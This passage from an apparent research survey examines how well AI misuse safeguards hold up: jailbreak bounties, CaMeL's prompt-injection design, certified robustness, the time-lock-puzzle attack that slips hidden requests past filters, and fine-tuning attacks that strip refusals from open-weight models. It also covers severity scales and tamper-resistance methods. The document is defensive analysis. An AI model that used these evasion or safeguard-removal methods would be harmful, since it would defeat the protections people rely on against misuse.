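The improvements are larger than a developer could achieve just by refusing more requests. In Anthropic's bounty tests, serious breaks became rarer while the classifiers became cheaper and refused less. FAR.AI found that two companies' models withstood combinations of attacks that easily defeated two others, and attributes the difference to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Its head, Adam Gleave, had until recently been pessimistic about defending against such misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

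However, almost all these figures measure the effort of attackers at one level of skill with the tools of the time, so they do not show how quickly success would rise with a stronger attacker. Constitutional Classifiers, for example, held up well against people, but an automated search later broke them. The AI Security Institute's expert needed 7 hours for the better-protected system, but an attacker with tools that made the work 40 times faster would again need about 10 minutes. To find out whether a new safeguard reduces the advantage of stronger attackers, testers would have to attack the old and new versions with the same series of increasingly strong attackers, and none of the published comparisons did this.

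Making safeguards harder to break can still be useful, even if the added protection is temporary. The AI Security Institute points out that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become easy to obtain and widely available. It calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare. If they need only a month or a year of protection, the safeguard's eventual failure may not matter.

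How long one company's safeguards can delay attackers depends on its competitors. If Fable 5 refuses a request and Grok 4.5 can help equally well, the attacker pays $58, however good Anthropic's classifiers are. Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report relied on the same point, that a bypass adds little danger when weaker models already offer the same help. Strong safeguards protect most when no poorly protected model has the same ability yet, and each new release from another developer can change that.

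## Guarantees that do not depend on the attacker's skill

Tests of deployed safeguards measure how far particular attackers got, so a better attacker can make any of the results obsolete. A guarantee is a proof that no attacker within stated limits can cause a particular failure, even with methods nobody has invented yet. It gives an upper bound on R(A), the worst-case success rate over the set A of attacks an attacker can find, whereas red-teaming gives only a lower bound.

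A proof that a safeguard holds must define exactly which attacks it covers. The definition can limit how much an attacker changes an input, which parts of the system the attacker controls, or how much computing power the attacker has. The proof doesn't cover attacks that exceed these limits, so the guarantee is useful only to the extent that real attackers stay within them.

### Certified robustness

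Randomized smoothing gives an image classifier a guarantee of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on all the copies and return the most common label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the chance that a noisy copy gets that label.
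4. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it.

Any altered picture less than a distance r from the original then gets the same label, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019 without assuming anything about the attacker's method. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d, the noisy copies of the old and new pictures still overlap heavily. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability p on the original, the one whose probability drops most after the shift divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than r.

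Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. By the rule of three, p is at least 0.997 with 95 percent confidence, so r is about 1.37. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 color values, and the certificate covers an attacker who changes all of them by 6 of 255 brightness levels or changes a single value from 0 to 1. If a million copies all got the same label, r would rise only to about 2.26. The rule of three is more trustworthy here than in red-teaming because the defender draws the noise, so an attacker cannot make the sample unrepresentative. But every answer requires a thousand runs of the classifier, and stronger noise makes pictures harder to recognize.

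The certificate is useful only if all pictures within the radius should get the same label. This is reasonable for slight changes in brightness, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer. For text, a developer could measure the radius in changed words and certify that no three-word change alters a filter's verdict. That might stop an attacker who adds a very short string, but rewriting the whole request changes far more words than any such certificate covers.

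For text, it can be more practical to limit how many sources the attacker controls. RobustRAG, a defense for models that answer from retrieved documents, processes the documents in separate groups and combines the results. In a simplified example, a model reads ten web pages separately, and nine lead to the same answer. An attacker who takes over three of those nine can write anything there, but the original answer still wins by six to four. With a fourth page, the attacker could force a tie. The guarantee holds however clever the planted text is, but it fails if the attacker controls enough pages.

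### Separating instructions from data in AI agents

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to prompt injection with a defense called CaMeL. CaMeL is built on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey malicious text, and it limits what can happen as a result. Most of the injection defenses described earlier, such as MELON, instead try to detect such text or teach a model to ignore it.

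Suppose an editor asks an assistant to send a manuscript to the reviewer whose address is in the latest email. One model receives only the editor's request and writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the manuscript. A second model extracts the address from the email but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks those records against a security policy before each tool call. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using this system, CaMeL, in companies, these checks can stop an attack that simpler restrictions would miss. Without them, for example, an injection could use an agent's permission to send email to leak private data in a plausible message.

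An instruction in the email to delete the editor's calendar has no effect, because the program was complete before any model read the email. This rules out all attacks that work by adding or replacing steps, however persuasive the text is. The injection could still make the second model extract the attacker's address. To keep the manuscript from going there, the company needs a policy such as "send manuscripts only to addresses in our contact list". That policy would also block sending the manuscript to a legitimate new reviewer.

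The June 2025 version of the CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77 percent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantee in force, a moderate drop from the 84 percent completed by an undefended system. Two of the filters tested earlier reduced task completion far more and still let most attacks through, although those tests used a different model.

CaMeL still has several weaknesses. Someone has to write correct policies. Tasks such as "do what this email asks" are difficult because the plan itself depends on untrusted text. The plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that the remaining features, including error handling, make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. An injection can also make the assistant write a false summary without taking any forbidden action. CaMeL treats the user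 as trusted, so it does not protect against a user who wants dangerous information.

### A proved boundary and a measured defense

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) tested a proved boundary and an ordinary defense in the same system. The system gives every input a trust level based on how it arrived. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. A value computed from several inputs gets the lowest level among them. Ordinary software, which Shkolnikov calls the monitor, takes the task from the highest-ranking input and permits an outside action only if the inputs controlling that action rank high enough.

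There are only a few trust levels, so a program could check the rules in all 8,729 input configurations up to a certain size. It found none in which untrusted text changed the task or authorized an action. A short mathematical argument extends this finding to larger configurations, because adding an input can lower a result's trust level but never raise it. The proof holds even if the model's supplier has sabotaged the model, but it assumes that the monitor's code works as specified and that the operator assigns every input to the right channel.

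The proof does not cover what the model writes, so the system has the model reduce untrusted text to plain facts and then label each piece with its trust level. The table shows how well both parts held up, with ranges giving 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 0 of 8 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |
| Injections the written answer resisted | 94% (88–97%) | 87% (70–95%) |

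Without the defense, the model resisted 27 percent of the fixed attacks. The adaptive attacker, another language model, had ten tries at each of 30 scenarios and used changes such as making the system answer with a translation or a haiku. An attacker with a reconstructed copy of the defense did no better than one that saw only the outputs, although the second attacker learned from a judge model which attempts had worked.

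The drop from 94 to 87 percent may be due to chance. Four of the 30 adaptive attacks succeeded, and at the failure rate from the fixed test, four or more would succeed about one time in ten. The attacker was also only slightly larger than the model it attacked, and earlier sections give good reasons to expect stronger attackers to do better.

Twelve failed attempts to cause an unauthorized action are weak evidence on their own, because they are consistent with a success rate as high as 22 percent. The proof justifies confidence that a thirteenth attempt, or a far more capable attacker, would also fail. However, the system can still give a wrong answer, which can cause harm if a person acts on it. When web pages or documents contained a plausible false fact, the system kept it out of the answer 82 percent of the time with the defense and 67 percent without it, but the samples were too small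 to establish that the defense helped.

### Cryptography and its assumptions

Cryptographers have the longest experience with unknown attackers. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A billion computers, each trying a billion keys per second, would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. In the compute experiments described earlier, by contrast, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before.

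But an attacker may know a faster method than guessing. Cryptographers therefore often prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks a cipher could also solve a particular mathematical problem, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. They then assume that no feasible algorithm solves this problem. Nobody has proved any of the standard assumptions, but people trust them because many experts have tried and failed to refute them.

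A cryptographic guarantee therefore covers every attacker who cannot solve the underlying problem. It replaces a vague worry about new methods with the precise question of whether anyone can solve that problem. A sufficiently good mathematician, human or artificial, could still do so, and AI systems tested this in 2026.

### What fell in 2026

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two hypotheses that computer scientists had relied on for decades. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and its exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995. Anthropic's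 Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in the proof checker Lean, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened the algorithm.

The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7 percent larger than n^1.9992, and a twofold gain would require a list so long that its length has 377 digits. These figures ignore the algorithm's fixed overhead, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. Standard encryption does not depend on either hypothesis. It needs problems whose difficulty grows too quickly for any attacker to keep up, whereas 3SUM could always be solved for ordinary lists. Some related hypotheses also survived, including one about the difficulty of satisfying logical formulas.

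The result weakens the inference from "experts have failed for decades" to "it cannot be done". It also shows how failures can spread. Researchers had linked many problems through reductions and taken those links as evidence that the problems were hard. Because of the same links, one new algorithm led to faster algorithms for dozens of the problems.

AI systems also found weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use. In November, the company published a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several of the new standards that the US standards agency NIST chose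 to withstand future quantum computers are based on these lattices. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, attacking the current standards this way would take far more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The danger is that larger keys would add less security than expected. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

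The December disclosure is more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics rather than the software, so they have been there from the start. The companies said the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public, but both will replace the cryptography in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

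Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advising people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected, though no official source has confirmed this. RSA and elliptic curves are the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the experts who know the details are apparently sworn to secrecy, so outsiders cannot check how severe the weaknesses are. Paoletto, in Newsweek's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that US agencies said the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, so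 a future break could expose messages sent today.

The disclosure threatens systems that rely on the affected assumptions, but not the practice of basing security on explicit assumptions. Because cryptographers had stated their assumptions, they knew which systems depended on each one and already had replacements based on different mathematics. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different foundations so that one discovery does not break everything. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, takes a similar view. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that confidence should rest on how well systems withstand scrutiny and adapt to discoveries.

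Neither the proof behind randomized smoothing nor Shkolnikov's check of all configurations assumes that any problem is hard to solve, so a faster algorithm cannot undermine them. Both guarantees can still fail if the software contains a mistake or if they assume unrealistic limits on the attacker.

### An impossibility result for filters

Goldwasser also co-wrote a paper arguing that cryptography helps attackers evade AI safeguards, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers filters that read each prompt before the model does and run much faster than the model. It proves that if time-lock puzzles exist, there are models for which no such filter can work.

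A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In one version, the solver starts with a number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Take n = 77, a starting number of 2 and t = 10. The solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and reaches 16 after ten squarings. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can use this to calculate just 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the solver has no known shortcut, and using more computers does not help.

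The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A simple text generator writes an innocent prompt. Such a generator chooses its words partly at random, and the attacker uses these bits in place of its random choices.
3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt. To detect the hidden request, it would have to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
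4. The model works backward from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The proof is valid, but it does not imply that attackers can always evade a filter weaker than the model it guards. Ball and colleagues prove that a model with this vulnerability exists by constructing one. In the fourth step, their model extracts the hidden bits without being asked, because its designers built it to. Ordinary training does not encourage this behavior. An attacker could ask a normal model to decode the text, but the filter could read and block that request. The construction is most relevant to models from untrusted suppliers, who might have planted such behavior. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses once considered artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum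 contracts in 2016.

The premise that the filter is much faster than the model is realistic, since developers want filters to be cheap to run. But a developer could use a second model as large as the first as the filter, which would roughly double the cost of running the system. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then need to ensure that the second model is safe. This concern is fair, but judging requests is a narrower job than answering them, and the two models may have different weaknesses.

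The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal signals. Anthropic's newest classifiers do have access, because their first stage is a probe that reads those signals while the model writes. The model in the theorem's construction would have decrypted the request by then, so the signals might contain traces of it. Nobody has proved that a probe would detect these traces, but the theorem does not rule it out.

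Time-lock puzzles depend on assumptions that could fail. If the undisclosed weaknesses made it easy to find the prime factors of n, a filter could solve the puzzle above as quickly as its maker. Newer puzzles based on lattices might still be slow to solve. One variant of the attack needs no such assumption. If the attacker and the model share a secret random key, the attacker can hide a single harmful prompt perfectly, however powerful the filter is.

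A developer can also check the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove that some harmful answers are indistinguishable from safe ones, but their proof hides the harm behind a puzzle that no practical computer could solve. Only a hypothetical oracle, which represents the answer's eventual effects in the world, can recognize the harm. This could describe a business plan with damaging consequences that nobody foresees, but it doesn't fit weapon instructions very well, because an attacker has to be able to read and use them. An attacker who shares a secret code with the model could read harmful instructions that look safe to the developer, but that again requires a model built to cooperate.

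So there can be no general proof that adding a fast external filter makes every model safe. A particular filter may still work well on a particular model, and a model can refuse a request after decrypting it because of its own safety training. Ball and colleagues' main recommendation is likewise to build judgment into the model instead of relying on external filters alone. The result does not affect CaMeL's guarantee, which does not depend on recognizing malicious text.

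### Why "do not help build a weapon" resists proof

All these guarantees concern events that a computer can check. A label changes, a program sends a file to a forbidden address, or an attacker recovers a key. "The assistant must not help anyone build a weapon" describes something that happens later and elsewhere. One way to define the help an answer provides is

help = P(success with the answer) − P(success without it),

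where P is the probability that the user succeeds in building the weapon. This depends on what the user already knows, what equipment they have and which other sources they can consult. The same chemistry explanation may help one person a great deal and another not at all. Ten answers may each add almost nothing but together complete a plan. No program can calculate this difference from the text, which is why the oracle in the filter proof is one that neither the model nor the filter can consult.

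Even a harmless rule of this kind is hard to define exactly. Suppose the publisher wants a proof that its assistant never reveals the murderer in the detective novel. It could prove that the assistant never prints the murderer's name, because software can delete the name from every answer. But even with a correct proof, readers could identify the murderer if the assistant wrote "the doctor's younger brother", or if they asked about each character in turn and noticed which name was always missing.

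Computer-checked proofs do not solve this problem. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that such proofs are highly sensitive to the theorem's wording, which often takes human experts to check. People can test an attack that recovers secret keys by running the code, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for weapon instructions.

A developer can get a guarantee by giving up flexibility. If the publisher's assistant can only choose from 500 answers that an editor has approved as a set, no question can make it reveal anything else. A company could do the same for a narrow service, such as answering questions about opening hours and deliveries. A general assistant has to write new answers to questions nobody anticipated. Its developer can still prove limits on what it can do with files, accounts and other tools, but has to rely on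 testing to judge what it might tell people.

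## Safeguards that can be updated after release and those that cannot

Testing will miss some weaknesses, so the developer's ability to repair them later matters a great deal. A fixed safeguard is one the developer cannot change after release, such as the refusal training of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It has to withstand every later attacker for as long as anyone wants to misuse the model. A maintained safeguard, such as a classifier on a hosted service, can fail many times and still prevent most harm if the developer repairs each weakness before attackers exploit it much.

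A simple calculation shows the difference. If attackers discover serious jailbreaks at random times, at an average rate of r per year, and each one works for d years before the developer repairs it, then at least one jailbreak works for this share of the time:

share = 1 − e^(−r × d).

If attackers make four discoveries a year and each works for ten days, the safeguard is broken about 10 percent of the time. If better tools raise the rate to 40 a year, that share rises to 67 percent, but cutting the repair time to one day would bring it back to about 10 percent. With a fixed safeguard and four discoveries a year, the first would come after three months on average, and the safeguard would stay broken from then on. A test before release gives some information about the discovery rate, r, but none about the repair time, d.

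### Discovery and reporting

The time d starts when attackers first use a jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. Developers find some jailbreaks through their own red teams and monitoring, and depend on outsiders to report others. A bug bounty pays outsiders who report a weakness, which gives them a reason to tell the developer instead of selling or publishing it. Anthropic has opened a program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive such reports.

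Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounties for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, has had mixed results when reporting its findings. Developers listened but disputed how severe the findings were, set their own schedules for fixes and did not promise to act.

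### Grading severity

A developer that receives many reports has to triage them, which means deciding which to handle first. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that companies and governments could use to discuss how serious a jailbreak is (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale combines scores on four axes.

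| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond existing tools | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the output into an attack takes much skill and effort | The model does most of the work |
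| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public or very easy to find |

The sum determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if a repair will take a long time.

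If a jailbreak gives attackers no capability gain, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common software component that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. Every vulnerability scanner now detects it, so the same model behavior would score CJS-0 today.

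This makes sense for triage, since repairing the second jailbreak would take nothing away from attackers. But the score measures what one model adds to the tools already available, so it can fall when other tools become more dangerous. It can also rise after triage, because a secret technique scores much higher on discoverability once somebody leaks it and may unlock far more in the developer's next model. Developers therefore need to rescore unrepaired jailbreaks periodically.

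In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the software industry's scoring system for ordinary vulnerabilities. The framework grades each jailbreak on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale could settle some of the disputes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, although a company could score a jailbreak without committing to a repair date.

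### How much defenders learn from one example

Blocking only the reported prompt is of little use, because attackers can reword it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They used six kinds of attack on three models, each protected by a classifier that reads the user's input. For each kind, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of the example with different harmful goals, and trained the classifier on these and on harmless requests.

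Training the classifier on imitations of the original examples cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same six kinds, and more than 15-fold on variants it had not seen, such as a different cipher or an added layer of misspellings. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Most of the benefit came from the imitations, since training on the original examples alone left an average success rate of 12 percent over both sets of attacks, compared with about 1.3 percent after training on the imitations. Other repairs generalized less well. For example, automatically written text filters blocked the original kinds of attack well but did much worse on variants.

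The researchers chose the variants in advance, so the experiment was a static test of the repaired system. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might design around it. The GPT-5.6 results described earlier also suggest that repairs work best on familiar attacks, since the model still failed on some of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI kept out of its training. A retest should therefore include new attacks on the repaired system and also measure how many harmless requests it now blocks.

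Testing should also include old attacks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every field tested. Anyone with access to the hosted service could use the jailbreak. DeepSeek cannot change downloaded copies of the model, but it could have fixed the hosted service and had not.

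### What repairs cannot undo

A developer cannot repair a weakness it doesn't know about. Peng and colleagues assume the developer can recognize a harmful answer afterward, even if it could not stop the answer in time. This assumption is least likely to hold when attackers make both their requests and the answers look harmless. Bounties help most when most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. A criminal or a government with a private jailbreak may value it far more than any bounty.

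A repair also cannot undo answers the model has already given. Peng and colleagues consider rapid repair suitable when each failure does little damage, but inadequate on its own when a single answer could cause great harm. The developer has many chances to notice an attacker who needs weeks of help from the model, but someone who needs only a single page may finish before anyone reads the logs. Developers are more likely to catch a new jailbreak in time if attackers first try it on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word.

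### Removing safeguards from an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair the safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans all depend on software that the developer runs, and anyone who downloads the model can run it without that software.

Refusals are part of the model's parameters, but its owner can change those too. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on new examples, adjusting the parameters slightly after each small batch. A few of these steps can be enough to remove refusals. The underlying knowledge usually remains, because refusal training teaches the model when to withhold an answer without making it forget the answer.

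Researchers have therefore looked for tamper-resistant safeguards, which stay in place when someone modifies the model's parameters. One approach trains the model to resist further training, and another keeps it from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

### Training a model to resist further training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of the first kind called TAR. It works as follows:

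1. Train the model so that its internal signals become meaningless when it reads about the forbidden subject.
2. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on that subject for 64 steps.
3. Adjust the original model so that a copy fine-tuned in this way would remain uncertain about the subject.
4. At the same time, train the original on other material so that it keeps its other abilities.
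5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 hundreds of times with different simulated attackers.

In symbols, TAR looks for parameters θ that minimize

λ × (average of L(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + R(θ),

where L is low if the attacked copy is still ignorant, R is low if the original still works well on other subjects, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Guessing gives 25 percent. Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 percent on the biosecurity questions without a defense and 28.1 percent with TAR. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the average with TAR was 35.2 percent. With an earlier method, RMU, the score rose from 31.2 to 64.9 percent under the same attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

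In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of these attacks with the original software and settings. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The best run of each attack brought the score above 60 percent, close to that of the undefended model. Standard fine-tuning software and a slightly different training schedule each made the attacks more reliable.

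The new schedule worked because TAR mainly made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, and the schedule avoided that instability. The knowledge was still in the model and became accessible again. In an early version of the model, putting the questions in the usual chat format was enough to raise the score from about 25 to over 45 percent. The developers corrected a mistake in the training data, and the next version no longer had this weakness. But it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model.

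TAR's paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps in the version Qi and colleagues examined, while the revised version claims hundreds. Qi and colleagues also broke RepNoise, a similar defense, in some settings by shuffling the training examples and repeating the attack several times. Other methods of making a finished model forget have done no better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods.

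### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered the training text using a list of terms related to biological threats. One version removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8 percent of the total. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, knew much less about the filtered subject than a model trained on unfiltered text, but did about as well on other subjects.

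The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards, circuit breaking, but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

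This budget was large for research on tamper resistance but small for an attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used about 0.06 percent as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues call this "not a very large amount". They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how good the material has to be.

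Filtering also has gaps that more careful filtering would not close. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Attackers can get some help from a publicly available passage without the model, so this gap matters most if the model can combine scattered sources better than they can. Filtering also seems unsuited to preventing general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on particular facts.

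### Larger attacks in 2026

Several 2026 studies continued fine-tuning until the filtered knowledge came back. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and compared removing individual words and word parts with removing whole documents. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model, undoing the word-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. *DETER* (2026), which also used medicine, actively suppresses the subject during the original training. Undoing this took substantially more fine-tuning than undoing filtering, but the two largest models still caught up with an unfiltered one well before the attack reached its full length of 0.08 percent of the original training.

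These methods make an attack more expensive but not impossible, and findings differ on how the cost changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found the opposite for models trained on protein sequences. Larger models learned faster at each step, but filtering had also left them further behind. The two results may be compatible if cost is measured in money, because a smaller share of a much larger training run can still cost more.

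The number of steps may not even measure how much knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that different parameters can produce exactly the same behavior, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12. The researchers rewrote the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model in an equivalent form. In a 293-step attack, this version regained the knowledge more slowly than the filtered model did, although nobody had removed anything from it. The result covers only this brief attack, but it shows that slow recovery is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

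### What "resists N steps" is worth

Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings of household safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A useful claim about an open-weight model would likewise include the model's size, the number of tokens, the training material, the methods tried and how much ability came back. "Resists 10,000 steps" leaves out nearly all of this and does not cover attackers who do not fine-tune. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that these attackers can often get what they want with fewer resources by manipulating prompts or the model's internal signals.

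A safe's rating assumes that someone will interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person working on a downloaded model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An online essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack at about $200. Better hardware alone makes computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year, and better hardware and training methods together make training about 4.2 times cheaper. For breaking a safeguard to cost at least $10,000 after t years, it must cost at least $10,000 × 1.4^t today if only hardware improves, or $10,000 × 4.2^t if training methods improve too.

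| Years of protection | Cost needed today, hardware progress only | Cost needed today, combined progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 | $27,000 | $741,000 |
| 5 | $54,000 | $13.1 million |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because it uses a rate estimated for training models from scratch, and fine-tuning may not improve as fast. Attacking larger models also costs more. If a model with 700 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens as one with 7 billion, the $200 attack would cost about $20,000, but hardware progress alone would cut that to about $7,000 in three years.

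No attacker would pay more to remove a safeguard than it would cost to train a similar model from scratch. The essay's example is Evo 2, a biological model that cost about $10 million to train. That cost would fall below $100,000 within four years at the combined rate, but only after more than a decade with hardware progress alone.

Comparing these costs with a single attacker's budget probably overstates the protection. One person who removes the safeguard can publish the altered model for everyone else to download, so the cost has to deter the best-funded person willing to share the result. The developer cannot recall either the original model or the altered one.

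A delay may still be valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare, and filtering has the strongest evidence of producing one. But few developers measure how long the delay will last. According to *Open Technical Problems*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. A developer that is unsure can offer a model as a hosted service first, fix the weaknesses attackers find, and publish the parameters later if the remaining risk seems acceptable.

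## How a test can stand in for a stronger attacker

Developers have to make release decisions before the stronger attackers they worry about exist. Testers can estimate what those attackers will achieve by giving today's attackers an advantage or a weaker target.

| Method | What it imitates | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give testers design documents, internal scores and freedom from bans | Attackers who have studied the system for longer | Little money, but secrets may leak | Testers may lack the idea that turns information into an attack |
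| Use attacking models without refusals and with far more compute | Richer and more skilled attackers | Computing power, and a dangerous tool to guard | The model may know only familiar methods, or may hold back |
| Weaken the safeguards, or test each layer alone | Attackers who have already beaten part of the defense | Special versions that outsiders must not reach | A new attack may beat several layers at once |
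| Attack at several strengths and extend the curve | Attackers somewhat stronger than any available | Many repeated tests | The curve may change when attackers change method |
| Attack last year's safeguards with this year's attackers | A real year of progress | An archive of old systems and forecasts | Next year may be different |

### Privileged testers

Extra access is the simplest advantage to give. A developer worried about more capable attackers can give testers privileges that no outsider will have, such as the model's parameters and the score a classifier gives to each attempt. Testers in the worked example by Clymer and colleagues also have an advantage in timing, because they may collect the forbidden answers in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages.

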